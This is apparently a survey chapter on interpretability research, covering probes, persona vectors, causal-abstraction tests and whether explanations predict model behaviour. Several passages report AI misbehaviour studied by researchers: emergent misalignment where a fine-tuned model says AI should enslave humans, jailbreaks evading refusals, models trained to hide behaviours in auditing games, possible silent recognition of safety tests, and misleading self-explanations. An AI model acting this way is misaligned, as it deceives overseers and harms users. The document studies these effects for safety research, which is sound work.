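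One study changed the test data for eight tasks by translating the text, altering names or using harder examples. Probes built from features often did worse than an ordinary linear probe. One task was to detect the phrase "living room". A feature named "mentions of living rooms" had an AUC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 on French. It was more active for the English phrase than for any of 15 translations, and the French phrase did not activate it at all. The Golden Gate Bridge feature had passed a similar test, but a user could not have predicted from the two names which feature would carry over to new cases.

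Kantamneni and colleagues also tested whether the feature probes failed because they included irrelevant features. Removing features with irrelevant names raised the AUC on two of three tasks, by 0.024 and 0.052, but these gains were much smaller than the loss from the change of data. Most of the failure came from relevant features that did not respond to the new inputs.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published similar results in March 2025 for the category of harmful requests. They trained probes on 4,046 requests and tested them on 3,850 from other sources. Some of the new requests used unfamiliar tricks to get past a model's safeguards, and others contained harmful-looking text in a harmless task, such as finding synonyms. Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect even on these requests. A single autoencoder feature could not fit the training data. A set of about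 20 features could, and it did well on the in-distribution test but distinctly worse on the new requests. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Even a linear probe did worse when it used the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations, which suggests that the autoencoder discards relevant information. The team decided to give autoencoder research a lower priority.

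The success of the linear probes does not show that they can predict the model's answers. Smith and colleagues labelled a request "harmful" even when a trick stopped the model from refusing it, so the probe is correct when it classifies such a request as harmful, even though the model helps with it. The probe shows that the model's activations distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, but this distinction is different from the one the model acts on when it refuses.

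Linear probes do not always generalize so well. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) looked for directions that indicate whether a question can be answered from the information given. On passages like those used in training, a linear probe reached an accuracy of about 0.9 and the best sparse autoencoder features about 0.8. Accuracy varied greatly for both on other material, such as equations with an unknown variable or questions about the ages of invented celebrities. The linear probe did badly on the celebrity questions, while a few of the features did well. A search based on the original passages missed some features that worked on the other material. Researchers may therefore be unable to identify a suitable feature until they have examples of the new cases.

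Features can still help people discover cues, as heat maps did for the horse pictures. One feature separated text by people from text by a chatbot with an AUC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to punctuation. Kantamneni and colleagues then noticed that the chatbot's texts more often ended in a full stop. They could have found the same cue by checking which words most activated an ordinary probe. Smith and colleagues used features to find formatting differences between their harmful and harmless requests, and removed those differences before the main test.

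### How narrow training spreads

The best case for reading concepts from activations concerns a model that extended a learned behaviour in a surprising way. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) further trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws without mentioning them. The resulting model sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, such as that AI should enslave humans. On a selected set of questions, about 20% of its answers were malicious. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The code was equally flawed in both cases, so the model must have learned something other than how to write it.

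Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the internal features that lead a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. They used a sparse autoencoder to compare the model's activations before and after this training, and picked out the features whose activity had risen most. They then raised or lowered these features to see which affected the answers. The most important, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, was most active in ordinary text on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original model give malicious answers, and weakening it in the retrained models made such answers rarer. Its activity also distinguished misaligned models from the others. In some models trained on a mixture of good and bad examples, its activity rose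 even though the researchers' test questions produced no malicious answers.

The examples of flawed code fit both a narrow rule about programming and a broad rule about behaving like a bad character. Training strengthened the "toxic persona" feature, which is associated with the broad rule, and this suggests how the category spread. The feature's name comes from a sample of texts, but Wang and colleagues also tested it by checking how the feature affected answers in other settings.

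Runjin Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Vectors*, started from a trait instead of a list of features. For "evil", they recorded a model's activations as it answered the same questions under two instructions, one to behave in an evil way and one to do the opposite. The persona vector v is the average of the activations under the first instruction minus the average under the second. They made similar vectors for sycophancy and for a tendency to invent facts, using two models with 7 and 8 billion weights.

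They trained these models further on various datasets and measured how far the activations moved along each trait's vector. This movement correlated with how strongly the trained model showed the trait, with coefficients between 0.76 and 0.97. Movement along one trait's vector also correlated with how strongly the model showed a different trait, with coefficients between 0.34 and 0.86. The traits tended to rise together, so part of the correlation was not specific to the trait the vector was named for.

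This measurement requires the trained model, but they also made a forecast before training. For each prompt in the training data, they compared how far the activations for the dataset's answer and for the untrained model's own answer lay along v. A dataset whose answers lay much farther along the "evil" vector than the model's own was likely to make the model more evil. The method could also flag individual examples, including some whose text did not look harmful.

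In 2024 Templeton and colleagues listed as an open question whether features could reveal that further training was making bad behaviour more likely. These two studies show that directions in the activations can sometimes reveal this. Predicting a trait score is easier than predicting a single answer, because the score is an average over many questions. A developer could learn from a persona vector that a dataset will make a model give malicious answers more often, without knowing which users will receive them.

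## Mechanisms found by intervention and how far they hold

A persona vector can help forecast how a model's average behaviour will change, but it does not show the steps the model takes to reach a particular answer. Researchers look for those steps by intervening on the network. Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, demonstrate the basic technique, activation patching, on a network that classifies sounds. They ran the network on a recording of a vacuum cleaner and saved one module's activations. They then ran it on a recording of rain, replacing that module's activations with the saved ones. The score for "vacuum cleaner" rose from 0.002 to 7.753, and the answer changed from "rain" to "vacuum cleaner".

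The module therefore carries information that distinguishes the two recordings, but the experiment does not show which information. The recordings may differ in pitch, loudness and rhythm. If the module carries loudness, the network may mistake a quiet vacuum cleaner for something else. To predict the network's answer to a new recording, we need a more specific claim about what the module computes and how the rest of the network uses the result.

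### Matching an algorithm to a network

Causal abstraction is a way to state and test a claim about how a network performs a task. Researchers propose a high-level algorithm with named variables and match each variable to a part of the network's activations. They then change only the activations for one variable and check whether the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, traces the general idea to work from 2017 to 2019 on when one causal model is a simplified version of another. Atticus Geiger and colleagues applied it to neural networks in 2021.

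Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, use a task about price ranges as one of their examples. A question might ask whether an item that costs $5 falls between $2 and $8. The proposed algorithm has three steps:

1. Set P to true if the item costs more than the lower amount.
2. Set Q to true if the item costs less than the upper amount.
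3. Answer "yes" if P and Q are both true, and "no" otherwise.

The test, an interchange intervention, needs two questions, a base and a source. Researchers run the network on the base question but give one variable the value it had for the source question. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network gives the algorithm's answer. Here are four swaps, with invented answers from the network:

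| Base question | Source question | Variable swapped | Algorithm's answer | Network's answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $5, between $2 and $8? | $4, between $6 and $9? | P | no | no |
| $5, between $2 and $8? | $5, between $2 and $3? | Q | no | no |
| $5, between $2 and $3? | $5, between $2 and $8? | Q | yes | yes |
| $4, between $6 and $9? | $5, between $2 and $3? | P | yes | no |

The network matches the algorithm in three of four cases, so its interchange intervention accuracy is 0.75. In the last row, the right answer to both the base and source questions is "no". The base has a false P and a true Q, and the source has a true P, so replacing the base's P with the source's should make both variables true and change the answer to "yes". This swap is a demanding test because the network could not get "yes" by copying the answer to either question.

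A network might fail this test because it takes a shortcut. Huang and colleagues saw signs that their model outputs "no" if the item costs less than the lower amount, without checking the upper amount. If so, making P true in such a run would leave the network with no value of Q to use. An algorithm with this shortcut gives the same answers to all price questions as one that always checks both amounts. The network's answers therefore can't show which algorithm it uses, but an intervention can.

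### Finding a variable in the activations

A network may spread a variable over many neurons. To find it, researchers often use distributed alignment search, which looks for one or more directions in the activations that behave like the variable. If h_b and h_s are the activations for the base and source questions, the swap replaces h_b with

h′ = h_b + RᵀR(h_s − h_b),

where the rows of R are the directions, each of length 1 and perpendicular to the others. The formula changes only the part of the activations that lies along those directions.

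For example, suppose the base activation is h_b = (3, 1), the source activation is h_s = (1, 5), and the direction is (0.6, 0.8). The base has a value of 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6 along this direction, and the source has a value of 4.6. The difference is 2, so the swap adds 2 × (0.6, 0.8) to the base, giving (4.2, 2.6). The new activation has the source's value along the direction and keeps the base's value at right angles to it.

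The search keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts R until as many swaps as possible produce the algorithm's answers. In the price task, Huang and colleagues found P in layers 8 to 10 and Q in layers 11 and 12, which is consistent with the model checking the lower amount first. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) applies the same method to cyclic concepts, which start again after the last item, and concludes that a Llama model reasons about them with ordinary base-10 addition.

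The search learns from a sample of question pairs, so its result has the same limitation as a probe's. *PLOT* (2026) points out that high interchange intervention accuracy supports a match between the algorithm and the network on the tested pairs, but does not establish that the match is exact.

### Predicting which answers are right

Huang and colleagues asked whether a mechanism found on familiar inputs can help predict a model's behaviour on unfamiliar ones. They mainly studied Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model from Meta with about 8 billion weights, on five tasks:

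- deciding whether a price falls in a range
- naming the person who receives something, given a sentence that introduces two people and says that one of them gives an object away
- naming the country a city is in
- answering multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects
- obeying an instruction to pretend to know nothing about Harry Potter when asked which book a passage comes from.

For each task they made two shifted settings, ten in all, by changing something that should not affect the answer. For example, they replaced the dollar sign with another currency sign, used Chinese names instead of American ones, or gave an exam question a fifth option stating that the correct answer was A. They chose changes that made the model less accurate.

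Their main method, counterfactual simulation, estimates whether an answer is right. For the question about cities, it works roughly as follows:

1. Collect familiar questions that the model answers correctly, and use them to find the part of the activations that carries the country.
2. Run the model on a new question and note its answer, say "Peru".
3. Copy the part that carries the country from this run into the runs for several of the familiar questions.
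4. Count how often the model now answers "Peru" to those questions too.

If the model reached its answer by its usual mechanism, the copied activations should produce the same answer wherever they are inserted. If they do so only occasionally, the model probably reached the answer in some other way, and the answer is more likely to be wrong. When an algorithm has several variables, as in the price task, the method checks each one separately.

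They compared this with simpler methods. One used the model's confidence, measured as the probability it gave to the words of its answer. Another trained a linear probe on the activations at the end of the prompt to separate right from wrong answers. Every test set contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The table gives the AUC for six of the ten settings, where guessing would score 0.5. The confidence column shows the best of four versions of that method.

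| Task and change | Model's accuracy before and after | Confidence | Probe at end of prompt | Counterfactual simulation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Price range, new currency sign | 96%, 91% | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Recipient, Chinese names | 98%, 83% | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Country, labels in another language | 90%, 86% | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.939 |
| Exam, misleading fifth option | 65%, 55% | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
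| Harry Potter, question rephrased | 97%, 92% | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |
| Harry Potter, longer passages | 97%, 96% | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.860 |

Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of the ten settings, and its average AUC was 13.84% higher than the earlier methods' average. Its performance also stayed steady as the shift grew. In one experiment, the prompt began with two worked examples about cities in a single country. The model's accuracy on the next city was 89% with Vietnamese examples and 72% with Surinamese ones. The best confidence score fell from 0.933 to 0.739, while counterfactual simulation stayed at about 0.93.

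The advantage was smaller where researchers knew only part of the mechanism. Exam questions on law and algebra share little except their format, and the known algorithm covers only how the model chooses a position in the list of options. Counterfactual simulation scored 0.785 on familiar exam questions, below confidence at 0.810, and 0.919 on familiar Harry Potter questions, below the probe at 0.940.

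These results are good evidence that the mechanisms continue to operate on many unfamiliar inputs. If the country variable had worked only for the original questions, copying it from the new ones would not have separated right answers from wrong ones so well. But the method predicts only whether an answer is correct, and it needs the model's activations for the new question, by which point the answer itself is available. A low score suggests that the model has departed from its usual mechanism, but doesn't show which rule it followed instead. We could therefore flag a doubtful answer about a city in Suriname without being able to predict which country the model would name.

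Variables with higher interchange intervention accuracy generally predicted correctness better, but some variables from early layers scored highly on these interventions and still predicted correctness poorly on unfamiliar inputs. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes these variables easily whether or not it answers correctly. An accurate account of only the early steps can therefore miss the step that fails.

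### Simplified copies of bracket networks

The overview by Cirillo and colleagues lists poor performance under distribution shift as the main limitation of mechanistic methods. One reason is that researchers usually simplify a network before interpreting it, for example by keeping only the directions along which its activations vary most or by sorting the activations into a few groups. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2024) tests whether such simplified versions still match the original network on new kinds of input.

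In one study, small transformers trained on strings of brackets, with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep, had to predict closing brackets whose opening partners were at least ten positions earlier. They were always right on new strings with familiar patterns of opening and closing, almost always right when the pattern was new, and right about 75% of the time on strings nested more deeply than any in training.

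The researchers described how the networks did this. The first layer computes how deeply nested each bracket is. The second uses the depth to find the most recent opening bracket that still lacks a partner, and the network then closes it. This method resembles an algorithm previously written for transformers. The method as described would work at any depth, so someone who relied on the description would overestimate the networks' accuracy on deeply nested strings.

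Friedman and colleagues then made simplified copies of the networks. The second layer compares lists of numbers to decide which earlier bracket to attend to, and they reduced these lists to as few as four dimensions, chosen using 1,000 training strings. On familiar patterns, the copies made nearly 100% of the same predictions as the originals. On new patterns, the originals remained almost perfect but the copies often gave different answers, so anyone who studied only the copies would have underestimated how well the networks generalised. Sorting the activations into groups instead had a similar effect.

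A different simplification produced the opposite error. The second layer normally gives most of its attention to one bracket and the rest to others. When the researchers made it attend only to the highest-scoring bracket, the copies matched the originals on both familiar and new patterns but were slightly more accurate on deeper strings.

A simplification that is harmless on the training strings can become harmful on new ones. In a hypothetical example, each bracket's score is the sum of a large part and a small part. In the training strings, the large part always puts the correct bracket ahead by at least 5 points, and the small part never changes the gap by more than 1, so dropping the small part changes none of the network's choices. In a new pattern, two brackets may differ by only 0.5 in the large part, and the small part can then decide which one the network chooses.

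The gaps also appeared in larger networks that predicted the next character of computer code. The researchers trained these networks on Java functions and tested them on more deeply nested Java and on three other programming languages. The simplified copies matched the originals less well on the new material. The gap tended to be larger for predictions that depended on one precise feature, as in matching a bracket, than for those that could draw on several nearby clues. An explanation may therefore be least reliable where the network comes closest to following an exact rule.

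### Several algorithms that pass the same tests

More than one algorithm may pass every intervention. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, call this a problem of identifiability, a statistical term for whether the data can single out one value of an unknown quantity. They studied networks small enough for them to list many of the possible explanations.

One network computed XOR, which returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. At least two algorithms do this:

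- (a or b) and not (a and b)
- (a and not b) or (b and not a).

The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. The researchers first looked for circuits, parts of the network that reproduce its answers when everything else is removed. They found 85 that did this perfectly. They then tried to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logical operation such as "and" or "or". On average, each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations, for a total of more than 45,000.

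They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching the network for places that matched the algorithms' variables. They found 159 mappings with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm, so the tests did not settle which algorithm the network used or where it was located.

Increasing each hidden layer from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000 and the median number of perfect mappings from 8 to 3,700. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced these numbers, but only up to about four operations. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few small layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

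These results matter less for prediction than they may seem to. XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from a small amount of added noise. All the algorithms give the same answers for those four, so any of them would predict the network's answers. The two price algorithms, with and without the shortcut, also give the same answer for every price. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that a practical user may not need a unique explanation if the available ones predict the network's behaviour and show how to control it.

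When researchers can test only a sample of the inputs, explanations that agree on the sample may disagree elsewhere, as the bracket networks and their simplified copies did. The choice of algorithm can also matter when developers train the network further, because changing a step that only one of two algorithms uses could affect their answers differently.

Méloux and colleagues report that choosing the simplest circuit still left more than one explanation in their experiments. They also question whether one extra neuron is reason enough to reject a completely different explanation. They suggest stricter tests that would require researchers to account for the parts of the network an explanation leaves out.

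Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, are more optimistic and argue that each network has one ideal explanation of its behaviour on a given distribution of inputs. They call an explanation faithful only if its intermediate steps match the network's activations layer by layer, in addition to giving the same outputs. This would exclude an algorithm that reaches the right answer by the wrong steps. However, to compare an algorithm's steps with activations, we first have to decide which activations count as which step, and a sufficiently flexible way of deciding can make almost any algorithm fit.

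### Mappings that do the work themselves

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that any algorithm for a task will perfectly match any network that performs the task if researchers place no limit on the mapping between activations and variables and a few further conditions hold. The main conditions are that no layer loses information about the input and that, at every layer, each possible answer has some set of activations that would produce it. The network also needs enough parts, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables, and its possible inputs must form a countable set.

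In the price task, for example, if a layer retains all the information about the question, a complicated enough mapping can recover the lower amount, the upper amount and the item's price. The mapping can then calculate P itself and choose replacement activations that make the network output the algorithm's answer. The swaps will all succeed even if the network never computed P.

The team also showed that such mappings can be learned in practice. The task was to name a recipient, and the algorithm had one inner variable, which recorded the order of the names. With a flexible mapping, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% in language models whose weights were still random. The mapping also worked for two small trained models that could not do the task at all. Adebayo and colleagues had used random weights to identify heat maps that did not depend on what a network had learned. The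 same check showed that a causal test with a flexible mapping can also succeed when the network has learned nothing.

A linear mapping, the kind used in distributed alignment search, gave more plausible results. In a model with 410 million weights, it came close to a perfect match only late in training, and its accuracy rose roughly as the model improved at the task. But it sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so it too may have been learning part of the task.

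In one experiment, interchange intervention accuracy was low when the names in the test sentences were different from those used to fit the flexible mapping. A mapping that had found a variable the network really uses should also have worked for new names. Sutter and colleagues therefore think that researchers should check whether a mapping generalises before treating it as an account of the network. The theorem guarantees that a perfect mapping exists, but not that anyone could learn it from a limited sample or that it would work beyond that sample.

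A common reply is to allow only linear mappings. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that nobody had yet found a causal variable that a pretrained large language model represents non-linearly, although there are examples in small networks trained on artificial tasks. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) also uses only linear mappings, partly because a successful test shows less when the mappings are more flexible. The restriction makes sense if networks represent the relevant variables linearly, but a researcher who assumes this cannot use the same test to confirm it.

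### Unrelated directions

Linear mappings can also make a network appear to use an algorithm that it does not use. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) begins with a rule that English does not have, in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural verbs. A competent model should not follow this rule, so intervening on the subject's gender should not affect the verb.

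A network with two activations shows how swapping values along a chosen direction can mislead. The first activation is −1 for a man and +1 for a woman, and the rest of the network does not use it. The second controls the verb, which is singular when this activation is negative and plural when it is positive. "The man" gives (−1, −0.5) and "the woman" gives (1, −0.5), so both take a singular verb. Replacing the man's value along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2 with the woman's adds (1, 1) to the man's activations, giving (0, 0.5). The second activation is now positive, so the verb becomes plural. Gender appears to control the verb, but only because the chosen direction combines an activation that records gender with one that controls the verb.

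The researchers call the result a parasite feature and found one for this invented rule in Pythia-1B, a real language model. They used mappings only slightly more flexible than those of ordinary distributed alignment search, and proved that the ordinary mappings can have the same problem under stricter conditions.

Even a plausible algorithm can mislead in the same way. To add 27 and 64, people add 7 and 4, write down 1 and carry 1 to the tens. Llama-3.1-8B gets over 99% of two-digit sums right, and earlier researchers had suggested that it might use a carry variable. Sutter and colleagues used a slightly more flexible mapping and found a direction that seemed to be this variable. Swapping its value changed the tens digit as it would if the model used the carrying algorithm.

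They then removed the two dimensions that the mapping used. The model still got 98.8% of sums right, compared with 99.1% before and about the same after they removed two random dimensions. So the model hardly needed the supposed carry variable to add. Networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part, so this is strong evidence rather than proof. But someone who had relied on the swaps would have wrongly predicted that the model could not carry without these dimensions.

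The case also continues an older argument. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues warned that a swap can succeed by activating a pathway that is dormant when the network runs normally. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that such a swap can still correctly predict and control the network's answers. That reply is reasonable if the goal is to steer the network, since the carry direction did change the tens digit, but it does not help predict how the network will add two new numbers when nobody intervenes.

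### Finding where an explanation holds

Some of the researchers who developed causal abstraction have proposed a more constructive use for imperfect results. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) object that a single accuracy figure does not show which inputs an explanation holds for. An accuracy of 0.78 could mean that the explanation fails at random on 22% of swaps, or that it works perfectly for some kinds of input and fails when researchers mix them with others.

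They trained GPT-2 small, an older language model, to evaluate a logical formula,

y = (a and b) or c,

where a, b and c were each true half the time. They then looked for a place in the network that carried the answer y. One early candidate had an interchange intervention accuracy of about 0.78. To find out why, they tested swaps between many pairs of inputs and gathered the inputs into groups within which nearly all swaps worked. In one group, "a and b" was always false, and in the other it was always true.

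When "a and b" is false, y equals c, so a place in the network that carries only c will look as if it carries the whole answer. Swapping the contents of such a place would replace c but keep the base's value of "a and b". If c is true in the source, the answer is true whatever the value of "a and b", so the swap succeeds. If c is false, the swap succeeds only when "a and b" has the same value in both inputs, which happens in 10 of 16 cases. The expected accuracy is therefore ½ + ½ × 10/16 = 0.81, close to the observed 0.78.

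The failures pointed to a variable missing from the algorithm, "a and b". When the researchers added it, they found a place in the network that matched it almost perfectly. They then repeated the procedure on an earlier, less accurate match for "a and b", which led them to the variable "a". They thus recovered the algorithm's structure from a starting hypothesis that contained only the answer.

They also trained classifiers to predict a new input's group, using either the truth values of a, b and c or features from a sparse autoencoder. Both kinds of classifier worked on inputs that had not been part of the analysis. A user could therefore learn both the explanation and when to rely on it. But the analysis had already covered all eight combinations of a, b and c. The method also leaves out inputs that the model gets wrong, to separate failures of the explanation from failures of the model.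 Those are the inputs that users of a tumour detector at a new hospital would most need to predict.

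## Explanations in words and the prediction of edited prompts

Someone who reads a circuit diagram or a list of active features still has to work out what it implies for a new input. A written explanation such as "camel, because the ground is sandy" makes this easier by suggesting that the answer would change if the ground were different. Researchers can test this by changing the ground in the input and running the model again.

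Counterfactual simulatability is how well an observer can use an explanation to predict a model's answer to an altered input. Hase and Bansal had earlier tested this with students as the observers, but the observer can also be another model. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to apply the idea to free-form explanations written by a language model.

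### A sandwich in Casablanca

Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca. It answered "yes" and explained that Morocco is a mostly Muslim country where people seldom eat pork. A reader would expect the same answer about pork belly, but GPT-4 said it was not hard to find there. The explanation was coherent and factually correct, but it misled readers about how the model would answer a closely related question.

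To measure how often this happens, the researchers had language models write related questions for each explanation. People then decided which answer to each question, if any, the explanation implied. An explanation's precision is the share of these implied answers that match the model's actual answers. A very narrow explanation can be precise because it implies almost nothing, so the researchers also measured generality, the variety of questions for which an explanation implies an answer.

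Precision was about 80% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on tasks with two possible answers. Reasoning that a model wrote before its answer was not much more precise than justifications it wrote afterwards. Precision was also unrelated to how people rated an explanation's accuracy and coherence, so training a model to write explanations that people approve of may not make the explanations more precise.

Nobody predicted the answers without the explanations, so the 80% figure doesn't show how much the explanations helped. The measure does detect bad explanations, though. When the researchers made a model justify the answer it had rejected, precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%.

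### Odd behaviour in real conversations

Most later tests used neat sets of questions or hints that researchers had planted in the prompt. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, looked instead for odd behaviour in a collection made up mostly of real conversations between people and chatbots. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Run a model on thousands of prompts and collect 30 responses to each.
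2. Have a second model, Claude Opus 4.6, read the responses and flag unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them.
3. Have the second model edit the prompt in 10 to 15 ways, collect 30 new responses to each version, and measure how often the behaviour still occurs.
4. Have a judge model score how well these experiments support an explanation of the behaviour.

One of the models studied was Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight model from Google. A user had asked it to explain an animation script containing a function called randomNum(max, min), which multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by "max", rounds down and adds "min". With the inputs 10 and 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma described the range as 2 to 9, and made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigating model renamed the inputs "a" and "b" and changed nothing else, the mistake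 appeared in 1 of 30.

Other edits ruled out other causes. Gemma still made the mistake 93% of the time when it saw the function without the rest of the script, so the surrounding code was not responsible. It made the mistake 57% of the time with the names "upper" and "lower", and 73% of the time even with a comment stating what the two inputs really do. These edited prompts help distinguish between the competing explanations.

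The researchers turned the experiments into claims for an observer to judge. Each claim is that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. To avoid borderline cases, they counted a claim as true only if the edit moved the rate by at least 50 points, and as false only if it moved the rate by 15 points or less. Renaming the inputs moved the rate by 83 points, so the claim about that edit is true. The false claims are plausible too, because each comes from an edit that the investigating model selected for testing. The labels depend only on the measured rates, not on whether the written explanation is right.

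### Putting activations into words

Karvonen and colleagues used these claims to test three tools that translate a model's activations into words.

An activation oracle is a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) describe a model trained to play Taboo, which had to help the user guess the word "tree" without using it. The oracle revealed both the goal and the secret word. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that such successes are hard to interpret, because an oracle might reconstruct the text around an activation and answer from that. An observer who can already read the text would then learn nothing new from the oracle.

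A natural-language autoencoder consists of two language models: one describes an activation in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained the two models together and rewarded accurate reconstruction. This encourages descriptions that capture what an activation contains, but does not directly reward correctly explaining what caused the model's behaviour.

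The third tool was a sparse autoencoder, which listed the 15 most active features at each chosen point in the text, with a short, automatically generated description of each.

### No uplift from three tools

The observer was a strong language model that read the conversation and a claim, then gave the probability that the claim was true. When it had a tool, it could request information about the activations up to five times before answering. The table shows the AUC (0.5 is chance) for 1,294 claims about Gemma.

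| Observer | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |

No tool helped any observer, and two tools made Gemini clearly worse. The result was the same for a second model, Qwen3-8B, and when the researchers included the claims they had removed for having vague or confounded causes. It did not help to allow more requests, show more of the activations, or have another model, Claude Fable 5, work overnight on better prompts and settings. All four researchers had helped to develop activation oracles, and three had worked on natural-language autoencoders, so they had no obvious reason to want the tools to fail.

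The observer did use the tools' output. In one case, a user asked for a small model for a chatbot, and Gemma recommended one that cannot generate text. The observer had to judge the claim that adding a reminder that a chatbot must reply in natural language would change the recommendation. The natural-language autoencoder's descriptions contained nothing about the difference between models that generate text and models that don't, so the observer correctly concluded that the reminder would make no difference.

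In another case the descriptions misled the observer. Gemma had to look up the goals that people set on the streaming site Twitch, and it filled in the channel name "xqc", which the user had never mentioned. It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The descriptions mentioned many famous streamers, so the observer concluded that Gemma had picked a celebrity and that changing the default would not affect the name. Without the descriptions, the observer had noticed that the name appeared only in that setting.

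With the natural-language autoencoder, Opus 4.8 more often predicted that an edit would have no effect. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% for edits that changed the behaviour and rose from 74% to 81% for edits that did not, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

One reason, Karvonen and colleagues suggest, is that the tools' output usually mentioned both what the edit changed and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. Among 479 claims in which the edit did change the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's output included the causal link for only three. For example, a description that mentions range limits and a wrong answer does not show that the names "max" and "min" caused the mistake.

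### Behaviour that researchers planted

The same kinds of tool had done well in auditing games, in which researchers train a model to have a hidden behaviour and ask an investigator to find it. For example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that investigators with a natural-language autoencoder did better than those without one at auditing a deliberately misaligned model.

Karvonen and colleagues attribute the difference to how narrow training changes a model. In the Taboo game, the secret word is active in the model although it never appears in the conversation, so an investigator can find it by listing the active concepts and picking out any that do not belong. In the randomNum case, no active concept is out of place, because the names that cause the error are in the prompt. The investigator must work out which of the prompt's many ordinary details matter.

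Results on planted behaviour also depend on how researchers planted it. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 language models. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a geopolitical loyalty, and did not disclose it when asked. The behaviours were easier to find in models that had learned them from artificial documents than in models that had learned them from demonstrations. A tool's success rate in tests on planted behaviour may therefore be a poor guide to how well it will explain behaviour that nobody planted.

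### What the test excludes

The observers could read activations but not change them. Karvonen and colleagues ruled out interventions because an observer who could edit the prompt could run the experiment instead of predicting its result, and one who could alter the activations could nearly do so. This restriction is fair for a test of prediction, but the negative result therefore does not apply to activation patching and other causal methods. The information needed for prediction might also be present in the activations in a form that these tools do not extract, or it might be in the weights.

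The best possible score is unknown, because some edits may have effects that cannot be predicted without trying them. The test also covers only behaviour whose cause can be isolated by editing the prompt. Developers most want explanation methods for cases that no edit could settle, such as whether a model behaved well because it had recognised a safety test without saying so. Karvonen and colleagues regard failure on the cases that can be checked as a bad sign for these harder ones.

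A common defence of such tools is that they are useful for suggesting causes, even if they cannot confirm them. Karvonen and colleagues took four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a strange behaviour, and described each behaviour to two older models that could not have read about the cases. In every case, each model named the cause among its first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. Although there were only four cases, the results suggest that a capable model can often find the right hypothesis from the behaviour alone, and that choosing between hypotheses is harder.

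### Asking the model itself

When the language model Qwen3-8B had to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them, it always chose *Phineas and Ferb*, which was first on the list. Its written reasoning mentioned that the show had been a big hit. After Karvonen and colleagues moved the show to the end of the list, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses. A reader who believed the stated reason would have expected the move to make no difference.

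Pingjun Hong and Benjamin Roth ran two studies of how much such explanations help. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, 28 volunteers saw GPT-4's answers to general-knowledge questions and predicted its answers to altered versions. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% without explanations to 63.4% with them, a difference of about 15 correct predictions in 700, which could be due to chance. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some volunteers dropped a correct prediction because the explanation contained a persuasive detail that had no bearing on GPT-4's answer to the altered question.

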